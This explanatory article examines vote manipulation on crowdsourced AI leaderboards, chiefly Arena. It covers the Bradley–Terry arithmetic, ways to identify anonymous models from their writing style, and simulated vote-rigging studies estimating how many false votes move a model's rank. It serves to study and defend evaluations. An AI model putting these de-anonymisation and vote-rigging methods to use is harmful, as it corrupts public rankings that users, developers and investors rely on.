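# Manipulation and vote inflation on crowdsourced AI evaluation leaderboards

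## How pairwise votes become a leaderboard

A crowdsourced AI leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models based on votes or submissions from outsiders rather than on a test that the operator writes and grades. The largest is Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena is a pairwise-vote leaderboard, meaning that it ranks models by people's choices between two outputs for the same prompt. Crowdsourced leaderboards also include community benchmarks, where fixed tests or automated judges score models or results that outsiders submit.

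A high rank brings publicity, customers and investment, and people also bet on which company will hold first place. So people can gain from pushing a model up the table without improving it. A person might vote without regard to the quality of the answers, perhaps from many accounts. A developer might test many versions of a model and publish only the one that happened to score highest, or tune a model to please voters. The effect of these tactics depends on the arithmetic that turns votes into ranks.

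Arena began as an academic project called Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of the site, traces its parent group, LMSYS, to a 2023 collaboration between UC Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. The first ranking, which Zheng, Sheng and colleagues published in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), covered nine models and 4,700 votes from about a week of use. LMSYS's own model, Vicuna, came first. The project moved to its own site in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024) and then became a company called LMArena. In January 2026 the company shortened its name to Arena and reported more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month. Most of those conversations never produce a vote. On 22 November 2026, after three and a half years, the main text ranking had 9,241,799 votes on 427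 models, fewer than the number of conversations Arena hosts in a week.

### One vote, from prompt to ranking

A battle is one comparison of two anonymous models on one prompt. A visitor to Arena's battle mode enters a prompt, such as a request for help with a cover letter, and Arena sends it to two models drawn from its pool. The answers appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B", and the visitor can keep chatting with both before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting options as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. Arena draws a new pair for the next prompt, according to its guide *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, and the visitor may vote as often as they like.

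At least one of the two models is always publicly available. The other may be an unreleased model under a codename. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which sets out the site's rules, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes from the site's side-by-side mode, where visitors choose two named models, and any votes cast after the models' names have appeared. The founding paper, also titled *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), describes a keyword filter that drops conversations containing the name of a model or its maker, since an answer that names its model is no longer anonymous.

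Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several later filters:

- Since July 2025 a language model has looked for prompts that ask the models who they are. It flags just under 4% of votes, and Arena discards them.
- For the most frequent prompts, the top 0.5%, Arena keeps a limited number of votes each and throws out the rest. This removes around 10% of all votes, far more than the identity filter does.
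- Since September 2025 Arena has also dropped votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

Arena has since loosened its rules on which votes count. In March 2026 it started converting a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and it has counted votes from those battles since 12 May. Voters in them favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to its statistical model to estimate the biases and remove them from the scores.

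Even honest votes are noisy. Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students rejudge samples of battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The students judged blind and had time to check facts. They agreed with the crowd in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who missed factual errors. The crowd's agreement rate seems respectable for unpaid voters, though both match-ups were fairly lopsided and today's top models are much closer in quality.

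### From Elo to Bradley–Terry

For its first seven months the site used Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use. If model A has rating a and model B has rating b, Elo predicts that A wins with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. After each battle both ratings move according to how surprising the result was:

new a = old a + K × (S − P)

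Here S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales each rating change. *MedArena* (2026), a similar leaderboard with clinicians as voters, gives Chatbot Arena's K as 4. With that value, if two models have equal ratings, the winner gains two points and the loser drops two.

The ratings update one battle at a time, so the order of the battles matters, and recent results weigh more than old ones. This is sensible for chess players, who improve and decline, but a language model with frozen weights doesn't change. Arena also has the full record of votes, so it doesn't need to update the ratings one battle at a time. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update on the method, reports that the ratings varied considerably under this online procedure. The team had tried to steady them by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and pooling the results, which gave stable scores but confidence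 intervals that were too wide.

So in December 2023 they switched to the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model a single fixed strength, and the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − α))

where α and β are the strengths of A and B. This is the same curve as Elo's on a different scale. Multiplying a strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adding a constant turns it into an Arena score. The constant is arbitrary, since only differences affect the predictions.

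What changed is the way of finding the numbers. Take any trial set of strengths for all the models. The formula then assigns a probability to every vote on record, and multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole record. Maximum likelihood means choosing the strengths that make this product as large as possible. In practice the software minimises the equivalent sum, over all votes, of

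−[h log p + (1 − h) log(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted chance that A wins and h is 1 if A did win and 0 if not. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. In a plain fit of this kind the solution has a simple property: each model's predicted number of wins, added up over all its battles, equals the number it actually won.

That property makes every score depend on every vote. Suppose A has beaten B in 64 of 100 battles, B and C have split 100 battles evenly, and A and C have not faced each other. The fit puts A 100 points above B, and B level with C, so A also leads C by 100. If the average stays at 1000, the scores are 1067 for A and 967 each for B and C. Now ten more visitors choose C over B. C moves 32 points above B, while A must stay 100 above B because their record has not changed. The new scores are 1056 for A, 956 for B and 988 for C. A has lost 11 points, and its lead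 over C has shrunk from 100 to 68, even though no one voted on A. Under online Elo, those ten votes would have changed only B's and C's scores when they were cast.

In a ranking with millions of votes, any single vote has a tiny effect. But a voter who wants to change a model's position can do so by voting in matchups that don't include that model, as well as in those that do.

*AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (Michigan Engineering, 2025) describes a study that tested several rating systems by how well they predicted votes held back from the fit. The researchers found Bradley–Terry accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons, and warned that it could overrate new models. They preferred Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports. Arena handles uneven numbers by giving each battle less weight the more often such battles appear, a scheme it revised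 in July 2025. This weighting widens the confidence intervals. Arena also adds features to the same regression to adjust for length and formatting, which it calls style control.

### What a lead is worth

Under the Elo formula, a model with a 20-point lead has an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.05)), or 52.9%. Over 3,000 battles, that is about 1,586 wins, compared with 1,500 if the two models had equal ratings. A five-point lead gives an expected win rate of 50.7%. In mid-November 2026, the top model was 87 points above the hundredth, so the formula predicts that a voter comparing the two would choose the lower-ranked one nearly four times in ten.

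Gaps this small take many votes to measure. Suppose a model plays n battles against opponents of about its own strength. The standard error of its win rate, meaning the typical size of the random error, is 0.5/√n. Near even odds, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 6.95 Arena points. Multiplying the two gives

standard error ≈ 347 / √n

At 3,000 votes the standard error is 6.3 points, so a 95% confidence interval, the range of scores compatible with the votes so far, extends about 12 points to either side. At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes it extends 21 or 22 points, more than the 20-point lead.

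This formula is approximate. It treats the opponents' scores as known, although they are also estimates, and this makes the interval too narrow. It also ignores ties, which tends to make the interval too wide, because results vary less when some count as half a win. The formula still comes close to Arena's published intervals. For a model with 4,273 votes, it gives ±10.4, and Arena showed ±10. For one with 819 votes, it gives ±24, compared with Arena's ±21, and for one with 84,375 votes, it gives ±2.3, compared with ±3. Arena used to calculate its intervals by refitting the ranking on many random resamples of the votes. Since July 2025, it has used a direct formula that accounts for the battle weights.

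### Ranks when the intervals overlap

The table shows part of the text ranking for the week of 9 to 15 November 2026. The scores, votes and rank spreads come from Arena, and the model names come from a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

| Rank | Model | Arena score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
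| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 24 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max) | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |

The left-hand column ranks models by score, with no ties allowed, and the rank spread shows the uncertainty in that ranking. Arena calculates a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. The worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above this model's lower end. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon's interval runs from 1516 to 1536. No other model's interval lies entirely above that, so its best rank is 1. Two other models have intervals that extend above 1516 (Argon's to 1527 and Muse Wonder's to 1517), so its worst rank is 3.

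Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new entry with under 4,000 votes, could rank anywhere from 9th to 50th. The model just above it had the same score of 1485 but eleven times as many votes, and its possible ranks ran only from 13th to 34th.

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a generous definition. Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 count as tied because both could be third, even though their score intervals do not overlap. The rank spreads may also be too narrow, because each score interval has a 5% chance of missing the true score, and in a table of several hundred models some will miss. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) used a public set of 140,000 Arena votes to compute rank intervals strict enough to hold for all models at once. These matched Arena's spreads for about half the models and were wider for the rest.

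TTS Arena's *Ranking* explains that the site, which compares synthetic voices, fits the same Bradley–Terry model but sorts entries by the bottom of each interval, so that a new entry cannot reach the top on a short run of wins. Sorting the November figures this way would have put Argon one point ahead of Carbon, 1517 to 1516. TTS Arena also counts only votes on prompts from its own pool, and only the first time a prompt comes up, whereas Arena's visitors can write any prompt they like.

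### Other rankings of the same kind

By late 2026 the text ranking was one of about twenty on Arena's site. The rankings covered chat (text, search, vision and documents), web development, image generation and editing, video, and agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Readers could filter the text ranking for harder prompts or for prompts from a particular occupation.

Some newer leaderboards are not based directly on votes. The agent ranking, introduced in June 2026, is based on signals from users' sessions, such as retries, file downloads and expressions of disapproval. Arena added AutoEvals in July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. These rankings come from reward models, which are programs trained on past votes to predict which answer people would prefer.

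*DSArena* (2026), a leaderboard for data analysis, describes two specialised sites outside Arena. Copilot Arena shows programmers two code completions inside their own editor, and SciArena collects votes on long answers to scientific questions. Arena's own text-to-image and image-editing leaderboards use the same blind vote as its text leaderboard.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The scores and intervals mean what they appear to mean only under certain conditions. One is that the models stay fixed. For that reason LMSYS began to rate each version of a hosted model separately when it moved to Bradley–Terry, and two versions of GPT-4 whose votes it had previously combined turned out to be 49 points apart. It also noted that hosted models can change without notice. Manipulation breaks other conditions:

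- Voters are independent. The standard error depends on the number of votes and takes no account of how many people cast them, so 3,000 votes from one determined person would produce the same narrow interval as 3,000 votes from strangers. In January 2024 the average was under three votes per user. Outsiders have trouble checking this now, because the public data carry no voter identity, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out.
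- Voters are sincere. The model treats each vote as an imperfect report of which answer somebody preferred. Careless votes mostly pull win rates towards 50% and squeeze the scores together. False votes, cast to move a model's rank, all push in one direction, and collecting more of them only makes the wrong score look more certain.
- Models are anonymous until the vote. Arena's filters remove conversations in which a voter asks for a model's name or an answer gives it away. They do nothing about a voter who recognises a model from the way it writes.
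- Published scores are not selected. A confidence interval describes the error in one score that would have appeared whatever its value. Arena lets developers test several unreleased variants before they decide which to release. If a developer picks the one with the highest score, it will tend to be one that was lucky as well as good, and the printed interval makes no allowance for that.

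## How a voter can tell which anonymous model wrote a reply

To move a model up or down the ranking, a voter has to know when that model is in a battle and which of the two answers it wrote. Arena hides the names until the vote, but language models have writing habits that reveal which one wrote an answer. Researchers use the term "de-anonymisation" for working out which model wrote an answer before its name appears.

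Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how strong these habits are. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and used 10,000 of each to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. On the remaining answers it named the right model 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. They then removed parts of the text to find out what the classifier was using:

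- With punctuation and formatting gone and the words in random order, accuracy was still 88.9%, so much of the signal is in the choice of words. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", and Claude preferred "according to" and "based on".
- With a placeholder in place of the text, so that only headings, bold type, lists and other formatting remained, accuracy was 73.1%.
- With nothing but the first word or so of each answer, it was around 50%.

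Voters also choose the question, so they can put it to every public model in advance, study the answers, and then ask it on Arena.

### Asking the model what it is

Huang, Nasr and colleagues published the first large test of these ideas on a voting leaderboard in January 2025, in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They worked offline, with answers they obtained directly from 22 models in Chatbot Arena's ranking. Some of the co-authors were members of the Arena team.

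The simplest method is to ask the model what it is. Huang and colleagues tried five direct questions about identity and counted a success whenever the answer contained the name of the model or its maker. They report that the best question worked more than 90% of the time on the seven models they highlight. In their full results, however, the same question worked less than 20% of the time on five other models, including the first release of GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not identify itself in response to any of the five questions.

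Even a successful answer usually reveals only the model's family, such as Llama, and not its size or version. This is probably because a model can only repeat what its training or hidden instructions contain, and the family name is likely to be more common there than an exact version number. Arena ranks versions separately, so someone who votes for every Llama to promote one of them also helps the other Llamas that compete with it.

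Arena's name filter is a bigger obstacle, because the voter may learn which model wrote the answer but the vote won't count. Huang and colleagues therefore consider direct questions less practical for a real attack, although they think an attacker could get round the filter. Direct questions still work for people who don't want their votes to count. *The Leaderboard Illusion* used them to trace 64 unreleased models to ten companies, but could not trace 14 others.

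### Counting words

The second method in Huang and colleagues' study uses prompts that don't mention identity, so a filter on model names doesn't block it. They collected 50 answers to each prompt from every model. For each combination of prompt and target model, they combined the target's 50 answers with 50 from a mixture of the other models and trained a separate classifier on 80 of them. They then tested whether the classifier could tell which of the remaining 20 came from the target, a task on which random guessing would be right about half the time.

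The classifiers were very simple. The best one used only the number of times each word appeared in the answer, known as a bag of words. Training gives each word a weight, which is positive if the target model uses the word more than other models do and negative if it uses it less. The classifier multiplies each count by its weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the target wrote the answer, using the same S-shaped curve that Bradley–Terry applies to differences in strength.

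On ordinary English prompts, this method identified the seven highlighted models with 92.0% to 95.8% accuracy. Using only the number of words in the answer was less accurate, at 67% to 78%. Specialised prompts, such as maths problems, and prompts in languages other than English made the models easier to tell apart, and accuracy passed 95% with the best prompts. Since an attacker can choose the prompts, accuracy on the best ones seems to be the better measure of the risk.

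Each classifier works for only one prompt. One that has learned which words GPT-4o mini uses to explain identity theft, for example, is little help with a question about cheese. The attacker must therefore either reuse prepared prompts or keep preparing new ones. Reuse is risky on Arena, which limits how many votes it keeps for its most frequent prompts. Huang and colleagues suggest going further by rejecting repeated prompts or giving them less weight.

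### A detector that works on new prompts

Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, built detectors without this drawback. They gathered answers to 1,400 prompts from 12 models, two from each of six families, and trained one detector for each of three targets: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They used 1,000 of the prompts for training and 200 held-out prompts for testing. Each test was to pick the target's answer from a pair of answers to the same prompt.

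To train the detector, Cho and Kim first taught a small model to imitate the target, then blended this copy with its original version so they could adjust the quality of the imitations. The detector learned to score the target's real answers above the imitations, and the imitations above answers from other models. Training started with rough imitations and moved on to closer ones. The training objective is again the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to answers instead of models.

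The table gives the results on prompts from Arena users, as the percentage of pairs in which the method picked the right answer.

| Target | Word counts, 11 mixed rivals | InterPol, 11 mixed rivals | InterPol, prompt removed | Word counts, 7 near-equal rivals | InterPol, 7 near-equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9 | 90.8 | 87.9 | 77.3 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 66.9 | 80.6 |
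| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.1 | 94.6 | 98.1 | 76.2 | 98.9 |

InterPol identifies the source of a reply better than word counts do in every test, but not all of the gain comes from the imitation technique. Cho and Kim also tested a conventional classifier, a small language model trained to name the source of each text. It reached 89.8% for GPT-4o on the Arena prompts, only one point behind InterPol. On a second set of prompts, consisting of standard written instructions, the gap was 16 points. On the Arena prompts, a trained language model therefore identifies sources much better than word counts do. The additional gain from imitation varies a lot with the target model and the prompts.

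If the target gives better answers than its rivals, the detector might be measuring quality rather than identifying the author. To test this, Cho and Kim hid the prompt and had the detector score each answer on its own. In the column with the prompt removed, accuracy is three points lower for GPT-4o, one point lower for Gemini, and higher for Claude. Most of the signal must therefore be in the answers themselves.

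The test with near-equal rivals addresses a related worry, that the 12 models differ too much in ability, since some were small enough to run on a laptop. Each target faced the other two targets and five models with Arena scores between 1416 and 1428. Two of the three targets became easier to identify, but Gemini became much harder. The detector could barely separate Gemini from GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and got 58% of those pairs right. For Gemini, the conventional classifier did slightly better than InterPol (85.1%).

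It appears that models with similar scores don't necessarily write alike, and that identifying a model depends on whether another model shares its style. Closely related models often do. InterPol's weakest results for GPT-4o in the mixed pool were 74%, against both GPT-4o mini and a small Qwen model. Sun and colleagues' classifier was only 59.8% accurate at telling apart four sizes of one Qwen model, where guessing gives 25%. Training can also make unrelated models write more alike. When Sun and colleagues trained two models from different companies on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT, accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. It is unknown whether something like this explains the resemblance between GLM-4.6 and Gemini.

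### Why word counts did worse the second time

Classifiers using word counts identified GPT-4o mini with 95.8% accuracy in Huang and colleagues' tests and GPT-4o with 70.9% accuracy in Cho and Kim's. Cho and Kim argue that surface features become unreliable when models have similar styles. This may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also gave their classifiers very different tasks.

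Huang and colleagues tested their classifiers on new answers to the prompt they had trained on. A model that answers one question 50 times repeats much of its content, so the classifier can learn which examples the model tends to pick and the order in which it covers topics, as well as its general habits. Cho and Kim trained a single classifier on 1,000 different questions and tested it on others. Only the general habits carry over from one question to the next, and word counts capture these less well. The format of Cho and Kim's test should, if anything, have made the task easier, because choosing between two answers is simpler than judging one alone. The two studies also used different models, mostly from 2024 in the earlier study and a mixture of 2024 and 2025 in the later one.

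More training data would probably close part of the gap. Sun and colleagues trained a similarly simple classifier, based on single words and pairs of words, on 10,000 answers from each of five models. It identified the right model 85.5% of the time. However, none of the five was closely related to another, which makes them easier to tell apart.

Limiting repeated prompts on Arena would hamper someone who relies on per-prompt classifiers, but would do little against a detector that works on any question, including questions copied from real users.

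### What a developer can do that an outsider cannot

Cho and Kim assume the attacker is a developer trying to promote its own model. Such a developer has easier options than training a detector. Huang and colleagues point out that a company that serves its model from its own computers can log every answer the model produces. It could then check the answers in a battle against the log, without the errors of a statistical guess.

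A developer could also watermark its model's replies. A watermark is a faint statistical pattern in word choice, invisible to readers but detectable by someone who knows how the pattern works. Huang and colleagues think watermarks could push identification accuracy to 100%. They also mention that a developer could train a model to respond in a recognisable way to particular prompts. Since the developer knows what its model was trained on, it can find the questions on which the model is most distinctive.

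These methods are mostly closed to outsiders. Not every model has a watermark, and companies that use watermarks don't normally publish the details. The methods also mainly help a developer promote its own models, since it has no logs of a competitor's answers. It would need a classifier, like anyone else, to recognize a rival's answers and vote against them. Logs are less useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download, when another company runs them.

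A developer's advantage in recognizing its own model is greatest before release, when outsiders cannot query the model directly and so have no easy way to collect training examples. The developer already has the model and usually runs it too.

### Guessing who is behind a codename

Arena's policy gives each unreleased model its own codename, so voters can share examples of a codename's output and speculate about who made the model. Google's *How Nano Banana got its name* recounts that Google needed a codename for an image model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, in late July 2025. A product manager combined two of her nicknames into Nano Banana. According to SlashGear's *Why Google's Nano Banana Pro Image Model Has Such A Weird Name*, people quickly speculated about the model despite Google's attempts at secrecy.

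A better-documented guess comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies and has no blind voting. A free model called Ox Alpha appeared there on 20 August 2026 with no maker's name. Four days later, 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026) reported that the most popular theory linked it to Z.ai's GLM-5 series. Users based the theory on the model's error messages, some of its phrasing habits, and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for the model. They were right, and by 27 August the model had been publicly identified as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash, as BigGo Finance's *Mystery 'Ox Alpha' Model That Took Silicon Valley by Storm Revealed* (2026) reported. Arena voters have less evidence, since programmers on OpenRouter can probe a model in ways that a chat window doesn't allow.

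Voters sometimes guess a model's identity from its label. In October 2026, three models with "aurora" in their names appeared briefly in OpenAI's public list of models, and testers then found image models with the same names on Arena, according to 智东西's *GPT-Image-3要来了？* (2026). OpenAI had not confirmed what they were. Voters also guess from how well a model performs. In September, Arena users decided that a model labelled as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash coded too well to be that model and must be the unreleased Gemini 4 Pro. 虎嗅's *Gemini 4 Pro疑似泄露，"AI减速"又成空话* (2026) reported this theory without confirmation from Google.

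Companies may not mind if people identify their anonymous models. 极客公园 describes anonymous launches as a form of marketing, in which developers abroad test a mystery model, talk about it and try to work out where it came from. But supporters of the company and of its rivals can also learn from a widely shared guess which model to look out for.

### How far the accuracy figures carry over to Arena

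The tests make identification look more reliable than it would be on the live site. In Huang and colleagues' data, half of the answers came from the target, and in InterPol's main test, one answer in every pair did. On Arena, the target is absent from most battles. Suppose the target writes one in every 100 answers that a voter sees, and a classifier is right 95% of the time, both for the target's answers and for other models' answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it will correctly flag nine or ten of the target's ten, but it will also flag about 50 of the other 990, so about five out of every six flags will be wrong. The attack can still work, because votes for wrongly identified models are spread across the leaderboard while the correct ones all help the target. An attacker can also act only on the clearest cases.

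The candidate pools were also much smaller than the 427 models on Arena's main text ranking. Huang and colleagues used 22 models, and Cho and Kim used at most 17 at a time. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy drops only slightly when the negative examples come from a larger pool. But Arena's ranking contains many more closely related models, which are the hardest to tell apart.

Detectors can also be less reliable on models that were not in their training data. When Cho and Kim trained InterPol against only seven rivals, it scored 92.9% against those seven and 85.4% against nine others, averaged over the three targets. Sun and colleagues left Grok out of a classifier's training and then tested the classifier on Grok's answers. Because it had to choose one of the models it was trained on, it attributed 82.8% of those answers to ChatGPT. Someone using such a tool to vote for ChatGPT would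 have voted for many of Grok's answers.

A detector also goes out of date as new models are released, because an attacker would have to collect fresh answers and retrain it for each one. The most recent target Cho and Kim tried was GPT-5, where InterPol reached 96.0% and the best word-based method reached 82.1%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 at the top, though nothing suggests that they are harder to recognise.

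InterPol's tests covered only single questions in English, whereas Arena's visitors write in many languages and can continue a conversation before voting. These differences may not protect Arena much, since Huang and colleagues found models easier to distinguish in other languages. Random variation in the answers doesn't seem to protect it either. When Cho and Kim regenerated Gemini's answers with more randomness, identification accuracy moved from 94.6% to 94.9%. Huang and colleagues expect similar problems with images and speech but did not measure them.

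All of these experiments used software, and none tested how well people can recognise a model by eye. A regular user of one chatbot probably has some sense of its style, though.

### Would rewriting the answers restore anonymity?

An operator could have another model rewrite both answers in a common style before voters see them. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that light rewriting would achieve little. They had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the answers of all five chat models and trained a new classifier on the paraphrases, which still identified the right model 91.4% of the time. Accuracy was 91.8% when the answers were translated into Chinese. Telling the models to write differently did no better. In a separate group of four open-weight models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the models were told to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they were told not to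 use formatting.

Only summarising made a large difference. When GPT-4o mini reduced each answer to a one-paragraph summary, accuracy fell to 58.1%, still nearly three times chance. The remaining signal presumably comes from the content of the answers.

These classifiers were trained on rewritten text, so an attacker would need examples of it. An operator could keep its rewriting model private, but this might only delay the attacker, because voters see the rewritten answers and then the models' names.

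Rewriting the replies would seriously weaken the evaluation. A summary removes detail, structure and tone, which are among the things people vote on, and for a poem or a cover letter the wording is most of what the user asked for. The rewriting model could also fix one answer's mistakes or add mistakes to the other, and the vote would then partly measure the rewriter. Style control avoids these problems because it adjusts the scores after the votes are in, but this means voters still see the original replies, including any clues to which model wrote them.

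Two models would be completely anonymous only if their answers to a prompt were statistically indistinguishable, and then voters would have no basis for preferring either one. An operator could at most try to hide the differences that voters don't care about, such as frequent use of "certainly", and keep the ones they do. A developer that logs its model's traffic could still recognize an altered reply by comparing it with the logged prompt and original answer.

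## How many false votes it takes to move a model

A voter who recognises a model still has to outvote the people who judged it honestly. Bradley–Terry arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many false votes that takes, and three research teams have measured the number in experiments on copies of Arena's voting record. Below, "the target" means the model the attacker wants to move.

### A formula for added votes

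Suppose a model has n honest votes from battles against opponents of about its own strength, and has won half of them. Someone then adds m false votes in its favour. The model now has n/2 + m wins and n/2 losses, so its odds of winning rise from 1 to 1 + 2m/n. On Arena's scale, odds of 10 to 1 are worth 400 points, so the score rises by

gain = 400 × log₁₀(1 + 2m/n)

If m is small compared with n, this is close to

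gain ≈ 347 × m/n

For example, 500 false wins on top of 20,000 honest votes add 8.7 points by the short formula and 8.5 by the full one. False losses lower the score by the same amount. Like the earlier formula for the standard error, this calculation treats the opponents' scores as fixed.

The number of false votes needed to raise a model's score by a given amount is proportional to the number of honest votes the model has, so new models and others with few votes are the easiest to move. A hundred false wins raise a model with 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum to be listed on the leaderboard, by 32 points. They raise a model with 20,000 votes by less than two points, and one with 80,000 by less than half a point.

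The effect on a new model soon fades, though, because honest votes keep arriving. Arena added versions of Claude Opus 5.5 to its leaderboards on 9 and 10 October 2026, according to its changelog, and by mid-November the High version had 15,793 votes on the text ranking. With that many honest votes, the same hundred false wins would raise the model's score by only about two points. An attacker would have to keep voting to hold the gain. But a new model probably gets most of its publicity in its first weeks, so a temporary gain may be enough for the attacker.

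The formula changes for models that win much more or much less than half of their battles. If a model wins a share w of its n battles, m false wins add roughly 174 × m/(w × n) points, which matches the earlier formula when w is one half. A model that wins only 15% of its battles gains more than three times as many points from each false win as one that wins half. For a leader that wins 70%, a false loss removes more than twice as many points as a false win adds, so leaders are easier to pull down than to push further up.

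### Voting only for the target

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues simulated an attack on a record of 1,670,250 real votes from 477,322 Chatbot Arena users. The simulated attacker submits prompts and votes for the target model (or against it, to push it down) whenever a classifier recognises one of the answers as the target's, and otherwise abstains. They assumed that the classifier was right 95% of the time, recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 interactions, and noted when the target reached each rank.

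An interaction is any prompt the attacker submits, whether or not a vote follows. The table gives both counts for some of the moves.

| Target | Honest votes | Move | False votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14,514 | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 20,071 | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 77,509 | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
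| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 2,443 | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 2,443 | 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

An attacker needs about 65 interactions to cast each false vote because the target model is rarely in the battle. If a site draws evenly from 129 models, each one appears in 2 battles out of 129, or 1.6%. Someone who submitted one prompt a minute, day and night, would need 31 days to move the second-placed model to first and 143 days to move the fifth-placed one there. A practical attack would therefore need software or a lot of people.

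The vote counts probably leave out votes the attacker would cast by mistake in battles without the target model. The 3,127 votes counted for the climb from fifth to first are 1.5% of the 206,000 interactions, almost exactly the share of battles in which the target would have appeared. But a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of other models' answers would have led the attacker to vote in more than 10,000 other battles, and an operator looking for suspicious accounts would see those votes.

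Six of the eight one-place moves within the top five took fewer than 1,000 false votes, but the number varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 322 votes to reach fourth place and 2,367 to reach third. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the third-placed model's 77,509 votes, which they say make it hard to displace. A wide gap in scores between third and fourth seems a likelier reason, because under the formula a model's votes mainly make its own score harder to change.

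Models near the bottom needed on average only 30% as many false votes as the top ones to rise a few places. LLaMA 13B passed 50 models with fewer than half the false votes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed to pass four. The bottom five models had between 2,443 and 4,995 honest votes each, and because they lose most of their battles, each false win also counts for more.

The attacker's other choices made little difference. Moving LLaMA 13B up 50 places took 1,383 false votes with a classifier that was right 90% of the time, compared with 1,246 with a perfect one. When the classifier found no target in a battle, the attacker could abstain, vote at random or always declare a tie. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place took between 192,000 and 206,000 interactions whichever option the attacker used. An attacker could therefore mix false votes with ordinary-looking ones and progress almost as quickly.

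### Voting in battles without the target

An attacker who waits for one model to appear wastes more than 98% of the prompts. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to use those prompts.

In the simplest case, an attacker casts a false vote against a model ranked just above the target, which lowers that model's score. If the two models have similar numbers of votes, this narrows the gap between them as much as a false win for the target would.

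A vote can also change the target's score indirectly, through its past opponents, as when A lost 11 points in the earlier example with models A, B and C. If a model that the target has often beaten moves up, the target's old wins count for more and its score rises too. One vote has a tiny indirect effect on a target that has played many opponents, but in almost every battle an attacker can cast some vote that helps the target.

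Min and colleagues used about 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models. They treated 90% of these as the existing record and used the rest to simulate other people voting during the attack. Their attacker identifies both models in every battle and picks whichever vote helps the target model most. One version of the attacker calculates this from the full voting record, and another uses only the public scores.

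The first tests assumed that the attacker always knew both models' names. The six targets, all small open-weight models, ranked 92nd on average. The table shows the average number of places they gained.

| New votes | Voting for the target only | Voting in all battles |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0–1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 2–5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 12–13 | 21–22 |

In these tests, the public scores were almost as useful to an attacker as the full record of votes, so an operator would gain little protection if it stopped publishing votes.

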